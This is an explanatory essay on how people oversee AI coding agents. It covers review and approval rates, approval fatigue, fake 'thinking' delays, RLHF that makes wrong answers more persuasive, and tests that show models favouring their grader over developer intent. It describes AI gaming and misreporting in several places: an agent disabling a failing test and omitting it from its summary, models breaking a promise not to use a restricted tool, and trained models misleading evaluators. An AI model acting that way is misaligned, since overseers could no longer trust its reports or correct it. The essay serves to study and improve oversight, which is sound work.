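Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests vary widely between studies. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), developers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), developers merged 61% of 11,048 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) reports that developers merged 54.4% of agents' changes meant to make software run faster, a lower rate than for people's. Agents and people may work on different tasks, so these gaps don't show whether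 reviewers are stricter with agents. A rejection also doesn't always mean the code was bad. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that developers often rejected agents' changes because the project had moved on or the change was too complex.

None of these figures includes how long anyone spent reading. Researchers usually know only the hours between a pull request's arrival and its acceptance, which include meetings, sleep and other work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found no significant difference in these times between agents' pull requests and people's. In the study of faster software, agents' accepted changes took a median of 4.99 hours, less than people's, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show that agents' changes get faster review overall, because it leaves out rejected changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that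 developers merged agents' changes several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even for changes of the same length.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and a review by at least one person for only 16% (calculated here from the published counts). These figures look less like neglect when compared with those for people's work in the same projects.

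| Pull requests in the same projects | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by at least one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From agents | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| From people | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Human reviewers took part about equally often in reviews of agents' and people's changes, but 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on people's changes. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody checked the agent's work, because a developer may have read it before submitting it.

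Researchers disagree about whether scrutiny is rising or falling. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for human changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

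These findings could both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues treat them as opposites. More agent changes may be getting a human review while each review becomes lighter. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, researchers can count the approval as an independent review or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone decides whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's.

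### Good work or little scrutiny

Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command that could delete files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Someone may reject a plan only because they would prefer a different approach.

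Users can approve 97% of requests and still be very careful. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A user who catches all ten and allows the rest approves 99% of requests, and one who never reads them approves 100%. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

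These results are strong evidence that people can approve requests with little scrutiny, but the exact rate may not apply to ordinary work. The testers used a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session reflects a comparison between different people. In addition, Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

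Another way to judge approvals is to follow the code afterwards. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 projects for about a year after developers had merged them. Developers changed or removed agents' and people's lines at similar overall rates, but they corrected agents' lines, mostly to fix bugs, at a 46% higher rate. Agents' changes also introduced more security weaknesses. These defects had got past whatever review the changes received.

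Xia and Miller found that each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes in a project went with a roughly 6% higher maintenance burden for agents' code. Skipping reviews may be part of the cause, but projects that skip them may also have weaker tests or messier code. At the software company described at the start, by contrast, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes as AI-written code spread. Counting reversals of whole changes is a cruder measure than counting corrections to some of their lines, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

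To interpret its own approval rate, a team could plant a few known faults in changes that can't reach customers and count how many its reviewers catch. It could also give a random sample of approved changes to a second reviewer with plenty of time. If the first reviewers catch most of the planted faults and the second reviewer finds little wrong, a high approval rate probably reflects good work. If the first reviewers miss the faults and approve risky changes as readily as trivial ones, the rate probably reflects little scrutiny. Both can be true, since an agent may be right so often that people stop checking.

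### What the reviewers were thinking

Suppose the reviewer had approved the refund change four minutes after it arrived, without a comment. The project's history would show the approval and when it was given, but not how the reviewer reached the decision. The reviewer may have trusted the code because it looked tidy, read only the agent's summary, or checked every line of the refund calculation and overlooked the skip marker. Or the reviewer may have seen the marker and decided that the test didn't matter.

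Researchers who study such histories therefore make the same kind of reverse inference about reviewers that reviewers make about agents. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that review time rose 3.5-fold as reviewers gained experience. Because comments fell and approvals rose, it suggests that changes spent longer in the queue and got less active inspection, not that reviewers became more careful. That is plausible, but experienced reviewers may also need fewer comments, or may have learned which changes from agents they can trust.

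Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts and online discussions about code review, sorting them with a language model and then building a theory by hand. Some writers warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", which fits the laboratory finding that people report fewer errors when reasoning sounds confident. Others were more suspicious of agents' code and read every line. Agarwal and colleagues present the effect of polish as a hypothesis for others to test. People who write about code review online may not be typical, and their general opinions about polish don't establish why someone approved a particular change.

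Even a complete record of approvals would not show whether reviewers thought an agent had acted deliberately. A reviewer who rejects a change that disables a test may suspect concealment, or may just want the test back. To find out, a team could ask reviewers right after some decisions what they read and why they thought the agent made the edit. Reviewers can be wrong about what influenced them, so the team would also need an experiment that varied the delay or formatting of the agent's output.

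## How product design and training can make the cues misleading

A pause or a tidy layout may be a by-product of how an AI system works, or it may be there because people like it. Product teams can add a delay or an animation that users respond well to, and training can teach a model to write in a way that raters approve of. Either can weaken a cue as evidence of what the system did, and an overseer usually can't tell from the output that this has happened.

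### Visible work during a wait

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value an automated service more when they can watch it work. They built a mock travel website and asked 266 people to run the same flight search. Some got results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw a progress bar, either alone or with a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it had found. The researchers stretched or compressed the same animation to fit each wait, and everyone received identical results.

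Participants who waited rated the service's perceived value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale when they saw the list and 4.96 when they didn't. Ratings generally fell as waits got longer, so the benefit came from showing the list rather than from the wait itself.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and one slowly, and said which they would choose.

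| Length of the wait | Chose the slow site when it displayed its work | Chose the slow site when it had only a progress bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Buell and Norton argue that visible effort makes people grateful, and that gratitude raises their opinion of the service. The amount of work seems to matter less. In a third experiment, people who read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait believed that the service had searched 53 sites on average, compared with 28 among people who watched the animation. Yet those who read the list valued the service less (4.49 against 5.13). In a fourth experiment, searching 36 sites rather than three did not raise participants' valuation by a statistically significant amount.

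Visible effort lowered people's valuation of a service when the results were poor. Buell and Norton also built a dating site. People who watched it work for 15 seconds before getting an unattractive match valued the site at 2.47, while those who got an equally unattractive match instantly valued it at 3.24. This reaction protects users only when they can see that a result is poor. In the refund case the flaw is easy to miss, so users would see a display of hard work followed by what looks like a good result.

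None of these experiments studied how people judge intention, and the services were simple search tools. A coding agent's running list of the files it has opened looks much like the displays in those experiments, but it may be an accurate record of what the agent did. Overseers need to know whether a display depends on what the system is doing or was made up, like the "thinking" text that Cox and colleagues wrote for their chatbot.

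### Artificial pauses in chatbots

Some companies have slowed down chatbots to make them seem more human. Lufthansa did this to Mildred, a chatbot that looks for cheap fares, after its speed "irritated" users, according to iTnews' *Lufthansa delays chatbot's responses to make it more 'human'*.

Designers often calculate such delays from the text. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier chatbot that waited 50 milliseconds for each character. If the refund agent followed this rule when the reviewer asked whether it had switched off any tests, a 40-character denial would take two seconds and a 400-character denial would take 20. A reviewer who distrusts slow denials, as participants did with human suspects, would trust the agent less because its answer was longer.

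Users' reactions depend partly on what they are used to. For *Faster Is Not Always Better* (2018), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues ran an online customer service experiment in which a chatbot delayed each reply according to the complexity of that reply and of the message before it. People found this chatbot more human and more satisfying than one that answered almost instantly. In a later laboratory experiment with 202 participants, a delay increased the feeling of human contact among people who had never used a chatbot but reduced it among those who had. Far more people have used chatbots since then, so the result for experienced users is probably the better guide today.

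In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass write that research on how response speed affects trust in chatbots is inconclusive. They suggest that users may lack the context to interpret a delay, and they tested messages that justify the chatbot's speed. Such a message can correct a misunderstanding only if it gives the true cause of the wait.

### Matching the pause to the question

Tan and colleagues, whose participants found answers more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, suggest that developers could deliberately slow down writing and research tools, and that a system could infer the user's type of task and adjust its timing to suit. Their paper recommends that designers "calibrate latency to task orientation", which in the experiment meant whether the user was creating something or getting advice. The technology writer Mike Elgan describes the proposal in stronger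 terms in *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (2026), saying that complex questions and moral dilemmas would trigger delays to match "the request's gravity".

One argument for such pauses is that they give people time to reflect. Designers call this positive friction, a small slowdown meant to interrupt automatic responses. The experiment offers little evidence that people use pauses to reflect. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

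The other argument, about rhythm, draws on research cited by Tan and colleagues in which very short waits rushed people into errors, while moderate waits helped them stay in control. But they also cite evidence that people perform better when waits are predictable, and that unexpectedly fast or slow replies can damage confidence. A delay that changes with how the system classifies the task would be harder to predict. Their own experiment also found no significant difference in the effect of a delay between creating and advising, so the case for adjusting it to the task is weak.

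Elgan objects that these delays would lead people to believe the AI had deliberated when it hadn't. He compares them to the drawn-out, fabricated progress bars that people-search websites use to make a report seem worth paying for, and thinks the practice is worse with AI because many users already believe that chatbots think or feel. He would prefer answers to arrive as fast as possible.

Tan and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves, writing that manipulating response speed sits "uneasily between positive friction and potential deception". They cite Shi's taxonomy of deceptive design, which calls simulated hesitation "performative deliberation". Users can't easily check the true processing time, and novices may be more likely than experts to trust a slow answer too much. In healthcare or finance, even a short artificial wait could be risky. The researchers recommend telling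 users when a designer has shaped the timing to influence them, or letting users control it. NYU Tandon also asks whether users should know this in its article about the study.

A pause can give users time to reflect without deceiving them. For example, a product could display a message explaining that it has paused for ten seconds so that they can reread the question. Answers might then seem less thoughtful than they do after an unexplained wait, but that part of the effect depends on a false belief.

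Hidden delays also deprive overseers of information. If the product had added seven of the nine seconds on the refund agent's "thinking" timer, the agent could have generated at most 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second, rather than 900. If the product sets the delay by classifying the question, a long wait mostly reflects what the user asked, which the user already knows.

### How training can favour the appearance of care

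Many language models learn partly from human ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Training then makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely, but raters can reward care only to the extent that they can recognise it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has three habits. It sometimes writes a plain answer without checking it, sometimes a careful-looking answer without checking it, and occasionally a careful-looking answer that it has checked. Checked answers are correct 80% of the time and unchecked ones 60%. Raters, who have little time, approve 70% of correct plain answers and 30% of wrong ones. With careful-looking answers, they approve 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The approval rate for careful-looking, unchecked answers is therefore

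0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%

In each round, training multiplies a habit's share by its approval rate and divides the result by the average approval rate. The average starts at 59.8%, so the share of a habit with an 82% approval rate grows from 15% to 20.6% after one round (15% × 82/59.8).

| Habit | Correct | Approved | Share at the start | Share after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
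| Plain, unchecked | 60% | 54% | 80% | 5% |
| Careful-looking, unchecked | 60% | 82% | 15% | 62% |
| Careful-looking, checked | 80% | 86% | 5% | 33% |

After ten rounds, raters approve 82% of all answers, up from 60%, but the share of correct answers has risen only from 61% to 67%. Raters now approve 68% of the wrong answers, up from 37%.

Checking becomes more common in this example because raters catch some errors, but it adds only four percentage points to an answer's approval rate, on top of the 28 points added by looking careful. If the developer also rewarded short or fast responses, that reward could easily outweigh the four points. Training would then favour careful-looking answers without the checks, even if nobody, including the model, intended to deceive anyone. Real training adjusts a model's weights instead of tallying habits, but it also makes higher-scoring behaviour more common.

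### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with real evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, basing rewards either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two responses. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who usually wrote a few simple tests of their own.

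Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer to the questions, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
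| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which problems it failed. Lazy evaluators can't explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

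After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. In the programming task, the trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. These were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

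Training strengthens whatever gets past the people or programs doing the scoring, so it doesn't always add polish. In this case, it made the code less tidy. But training has increased length, which is one part of polish. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a reward learned from website upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. Wen and colleagues also measured whether people thought an output was correct, not what they thought the model intended. Despite the paper's title, the results don't show that either model aimed to mislead anyone. The researchers call the effect unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it. They also tested a probe of the model's internal activity. Such probes had detected flawed programs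 almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but this one did little better than chance on the programs in this study. A probe that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made convincing.

### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model does what its developers want or what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities, with no safety training.

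When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it is following. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

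| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. An agent's consistent style could therefore partly reflect what it believes a grader likes.

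The researchers changed what the model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed too, which is closer to a test of purpose than anything an overseer can do with timing or polish. It is like rerunning the refund agent to see whether the skip marker stays once the test passes. But these were unreleased versions of o3, and the results apply only to the kinds of task in the tests. The early version also broke its promise less often after reading either set of invented documents, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general.

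An overseer reading the trace would have missed some of this behaviour. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. A model could also choose how careful its work looks. Højmark and colleagues review evidence that some models tailor their work to what they think a grader will check, though this evidence covers what the models submit, not how long they take.

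Højmark and colleagues also distinguish seeking reward from having learned a habit that earns it. Their example is a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how anyone will score its work. The refund agent may have learned both its tidy style and its skip marker this way. If so, neither is evidence that it was trying to fool the reviewer.

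## Trials of corrections in review interfaces

In experiments on people, telling participants to ignore a delay, or showing them a video at both speeds, weakened the effect of timing but did not remove it. Researchers have also tried changing the review process, for example by slowing advice down or asking people to commit to an answer first. Most of these trials measured whether people followed an AI's wrong advice. None measured whether people thought the AI had meant to do something, so the results are only indirect evidence about judgments of intention.

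### Slower advice

In the master's thesis *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Joon Sung Park (2020) varied how quickly an algorithm gave people advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. If they had merely taken slowness as a sign of quality, they would have followed the bad ones more too. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

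Other results are less encouraging. Efendić and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on slow algorithmic predictions, and hardly any of the chatbot users studied by Tan and colleagues described using the wait productively. The tasks may explain the difference, because people judging a picture can form an estimate while they wait, whereas people asking a chatbot for a slogan have little to check until it is drafted.

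In the refund case, the reviewer could spend the 40 seconds reading the failing test and predicting which lines need to change. Adding a wait where none exists takes more time, since 20 extra seconds on each of 180 reviews adds up to an hour.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts people before they automatically accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures.

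In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table pools the three forcing designs and covers only the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
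| Correct on all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad suggestions, but on pictures where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% (calculated here from the table), so some participants probably rejected good advice as well.

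The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The waiting version also displayed a message that the AI was "processing the image", although the suggestions were ready in advance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking, whose rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Those who benefited most also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so reviewers might switch the forcing designs off if a company let them choose their own interface.

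*Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests that the effect of a pause depends on when it occurs. About 30 people per condition answered science questions, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then made a final choice. After each question they rated their trust in the AI out of ten. When trust was low, one group had to wait ten seconds for the AI's answer and saw a message that it was thinking, although it did no extra work. This did not improve their decisions. When trust was high, another group had to wait ten seconds between seeing the answer and making their final choice. This second group made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately.

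A pause after the output appears gives the reader time to examine it. A code review tool could add this pause by disabling the approval button for a short time after a reviewer opens a change. Adjusting the pause to the reviewer's trust would be harder, because the tool would have to estimate how much each reviewer trusts the agent. The study's best estimate from past interactions correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings.

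The same study tested messages giving reasons why the AI might be wrong. These reduced reliance on wrong answers by 10% to 23% when people saw them only at moments of high trust. When people saw them every time, the benefit was smaller, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than those who saw no messages. Warnings on every change could likewise stop working as reviewers get used to them.

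Less evidence supports prompting reviewers to reason about an AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. The rest only clicked a button to proceed.

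None of the prompts was significantly better than the button at helping people find errors or avoid accepting flawed work. In the raw figures, participants prompted to identify assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the same prompt cut the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with the button. Because the two analyses disagree, there is little reason to adopt the prompt.

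In interviews with 12 other people, one participant said that the prompt about assumptions "helped me understand what the AI's motivation was". But the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write suggested assumptions for each step, and it had included planted errors because they told it to. A prompt to explain an AI's choices can therefore leave people feeling that they know its motives when they have seen no evidence of them.

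Reviews of this research conflict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such interventions made people more inclined to accept a machine's answer uncritically.

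*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For code review, this suggests making the check easier. A button that runs every disabled test would let the reviewer find out in seconds whether the refund code still fails.

### Correcting model rankings for length and formatting

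A statistical correction adjusts the scores without changing the output. Dubois and colleagues developed one for AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose AI judge favoured longer answers. They fitted a model that uses the two systems being compared, the difficulty of the question and the difference in length to predict which answer the judge prefers. Then they set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates.

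Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose that

log-odds of winning = quality + 0.6 × length difference

and that a system wins 62% of its comparisons with answers one unit longer than its rival's. Its log-odds are 0.49, of which length contributes 0.60. Without that contribution the log-odds are −0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of 47%. The system appeared to be ahead only because it wrote more.

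The correction worked fairly well on AlpacaEval. After it was applied, a model's win rate varied only from about 42% to 52% when it was told to write briefly or at length, a much narrower range than before. The ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena has applied a similar correction to its own rankings that also covers headings, lists and bold text.

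The method needs many comparisons, so it can correct a ranking but not one reviewer's opinion of one change. It can also penalise length that readers find useful, since the data don't show why a judge preferred a longer answer. It concerns only perceived quality, so a team could use it to study whether long, tidy changes get more approvals, but would need a separate measure of whether they deserved them.

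### Structured displays of reasoning traces

In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make long reasoning traces easier to read. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces from DeepSeek-R1 into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarise each phase. One display showed the phases as blocks, and another showed them as a timeline. Readers could click through to the original text in both.

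Eighteen participants each reviewed three traces, one as raw text and one in each display.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Median score for summarising the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median workload (lower is easier) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

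The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Felder and colleagues attributed this to the questions being easy; one was a simple sum about selling clips. Nearly everyone judged correctly from the raw text, which left almost no room for improvement. The blocks significantly reduced workload, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the displays to raw text, but neither display saved a significant amount of time.

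The summaries also add polish. In one published example, a summary by Gemini included the claim that the model had "rigorously verified its initial answer". A reviewer who reads only that phrase is reading another AI's opinion of the work and may take it as evidence of care. Felder and colleagues limit this risk by linking each summary to the original lines, and they do not claim that the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A display for code review could also link each statement about testing to the recorded command and its result.

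### Proposals that still need trials

The most direct proposal is to hide latency. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends revising or minimising typing indicators and word-by-word output in some uses, because they contribute to an illusion of human-like behaviour. A stricter version would delay every output so that the wait is always the same. Tan and colleagues' chat system did this by holding each answer in memory until the assigned time had passed.

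A buffer that evens out response times can delay a fast reply but can't speed up a slow one. To make a five-second job and a 90-second job look alike, it would have to hold the faster result for 85 seconds. When nobody needs an immediate answer, it is easier to put finished changes in a queue that shows no timers or arrival times. For an AI reviewer, the team can leave the timing out of the prompt.

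Hiding latency also hides real anomalies. Suppose a project's tests take at least 30 seconds to run, and the agent returns a change after four seconds with a report that they all pass. The agent can't have run all of them. The system should still record how long each job takes, check the times automatically, and alert the reviewer when a job was too short for the tests. The alert is less likely to influence the reviewer's first opinion of the code if it appears after they have recorded that opinion.

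Another proposal is to show how much computation a job used beside the normal range for similar jobs. The refund change might carry a note that the agent wrote 900 reasoning tokens and that half of comparable jobs used between 700 and 1,600. This would stop the reviewer from judging nine seconds of "thinking" by human standards. But the team would need records from many similar jobs, and new ones after every change of model or settings. The note should also use the word "tokens" rather than "effort", since people tend to assume more effort means better work.

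Unusual computation would still be weak evidence of a motive. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 changes involve concealment, and that a warning for unusual token use catches six of them along with 5% of the other 990. About 56 changes would carry the warning, and only six of those, or 11%, would involve concealment. (These numbers are invented.)

A team could also put every output into one plain style before review. A program can standardise code layout, and a form can replace the agent's summary with fixed fields for files changed, tests run and tests disabled. If a program fills in the last field by comparing the old and new files, the agent can't leave out a skip marker it has forgotten or wants to hide. This automatic check may help more than removing the polish.

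Rewriting free text is riskier. A model that converts a summary into plain style might drop a real caveat or introduce a mistake, and removing comments from code might delete the agent's reminder to re-enable a test. Reviewers would need easy access to the original. A plain layout also doesn't make convoluted logic easier to follow.

Finally, a review form could have separate questions for what happened and whether it was planned. For the refund change, the reviewer would first record that the agent disabled a test, that the refund code still fails and that the summary omits both facts. The reviewer would then choose between a slip, a shortcut, concealment and "can't tell", and would have to cite specific evidence, other than speed or tidy code, for any answer except "can't tell".

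This would let the team repair the code without first agreeing on the agent's motives. But it would take longer, and reviewers might search the log for a line that supports what they already believe. The experiment with prompts about assumptions suggests that people asked for an explanation can give a confident one without becoming more accurate.

### An invented audit

A team can measure how much timing affects its reviewers by showing them identical outputs after different waits. Suppose it prepares a set of code changes in which an agent disabled a test, and randomly assigns each review a wait of 2 or 20 seconds. It asks reviewers whether the agent disabled the test deliberately, and collects 400 reviews for each wait.

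| Wait | Reviews | Judged deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| 20 seconds | 400 | 168 (42%) |

The outputs are the same, so the wait can't be evidence of any difference between them. The bias is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 400) = 0.034

and the 95% interval is 12 ± 6.6 points, or about 5 to 19. The longer wait almost certainly made reviewers more suspicious, but the team can't tell from this audit whether the effect is modest or large.

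That calculation assumes 800 independent reviews. If 40 people each did 20 reviews, and each person saw only one of the two waits, some of the gap could arise because one group happened to be more suspicious. With a correlation of 0.1 between reviews by the same person, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large, and the interval widens to roughly 1 to 23 points. Showing each reviewer some changes after the shorter wait and some after the longer one would largely avoid this problem.

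Suppose the team then introduces a new review form and repeats the audit with another 800 independent reviews. Now 33% of changes seem deliberate after the short wait and 39% after the long one. The gap has halved to six points and is no longer statistically significant, but the form may still have had no effect, because the interval for the six-point reduction runs from about −3 to 15. To test the form properly, the team would need more reviews and should randomly assign the old and new forms during the same period.

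Removing the bias would not necessarily make reviewers accurate. Suppose the team knows that half of the disabled tests were slips and half were deliberate, and reviewers call 36% of each kind deliberate at both wait times. The wait no longer affects their judgments, but they can't tell a slip from a deliberate act. An audit therefore needs some cases with known causes, and the team should report how often reviewers recognise each cause.

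### Better evidence of intention

When a decision depends on what an agent was trying to do, its instructions are usually the easiest evidence to get. These include the developer's request, any standing instructions from the company and any files or messages the agent read while working. An instruction to disable tests the agent can't fix would largely explain the skip marker, and the team should then talk to whoever wrote the instruction. The prosecution in Coscia's trial likewise relied on what he had asked his programmer to build as well as on the speed of the orders.

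Training is harder to examine. The company that trained the model can check whether the training rewards could have taught the agent to disable tests routinely, but a reviewer at another company usually has to ask. If the agent had learned that habit, a shortcut would be a more likely explanation, but the agent could still have been trying to hide the result.

The log can show what information the agent had when it acted. Test programs commonly print the number of skipped tests. If that line appeared just before the agent wrote that all tests passed, the agent is less likely to have lost track of the skip marker. A slip is more plausible if the agent added the marker many steps earlier and the output never mentioned skipped tests. The software that runs the agent should record these actions where the agent can't edit them, because the agent may omit the same things from its own account as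 from its summary.

Repeating runs under changed conditions comes closest to testing purpose directly. The table lists the results a reviewer would expect under each explanation.

| Change to the case | Slip | Shortcut | Concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart just after the agent adds the marker, with the refund fault repaired | Marker tends to stay | Marker is more likely to go | Marker is more likely to go |
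| Require a list of disabled tests | Agent often finds the marker and lists or removes it | Agent lists it | Agent leaves it out or disables the test in a less obvious way |
| Tell the agent that someone will rerun every test | Little change | Some change if the agent expects the job to fail | Fewer markers, or better hidden ones |

These tendencies have exceptions. For example, an agent taking a shortcut might leave the marker in place after the repair because removing it takes an extra step. The last two changes are the most useful for telling a shortcut from concealment, because an agent that wants to hide something should respond to the chance of getting caught.

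Suppose the agent leaves the marker in and omits it from the summary in 31 of 100 runs when told that nobody will rerun the tests, but in only 6 of 100 when told that somebody will. The gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 35. This would be much stronger evidence of concealment than any response time. But mentioning the check might also reduce slips by reminding the agent to be careful. The team should therefore add a third set of runs that tells the agent to be careful without mentioning checking. If the rate falls just as far in those runs, the concealment explanation loses most of its support.

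The agent might also behave differently if it recognises the runs as a test, so the files and instructions should look like ordinary work. Rare behaviour is easy to miss, since the true rate could be as high as about 3% even if no marker appears in 100 runs.

At 40 seconds each, 100 runs take about 67 minutes in sequence, or less if the team runs several at once. That is too long to spend on every stray skip marker, and the reviewer can restore the test without knowing why the agent disabled it. But it is little time to spend when the team is deciding whether the agent should keep its access to the payment system.
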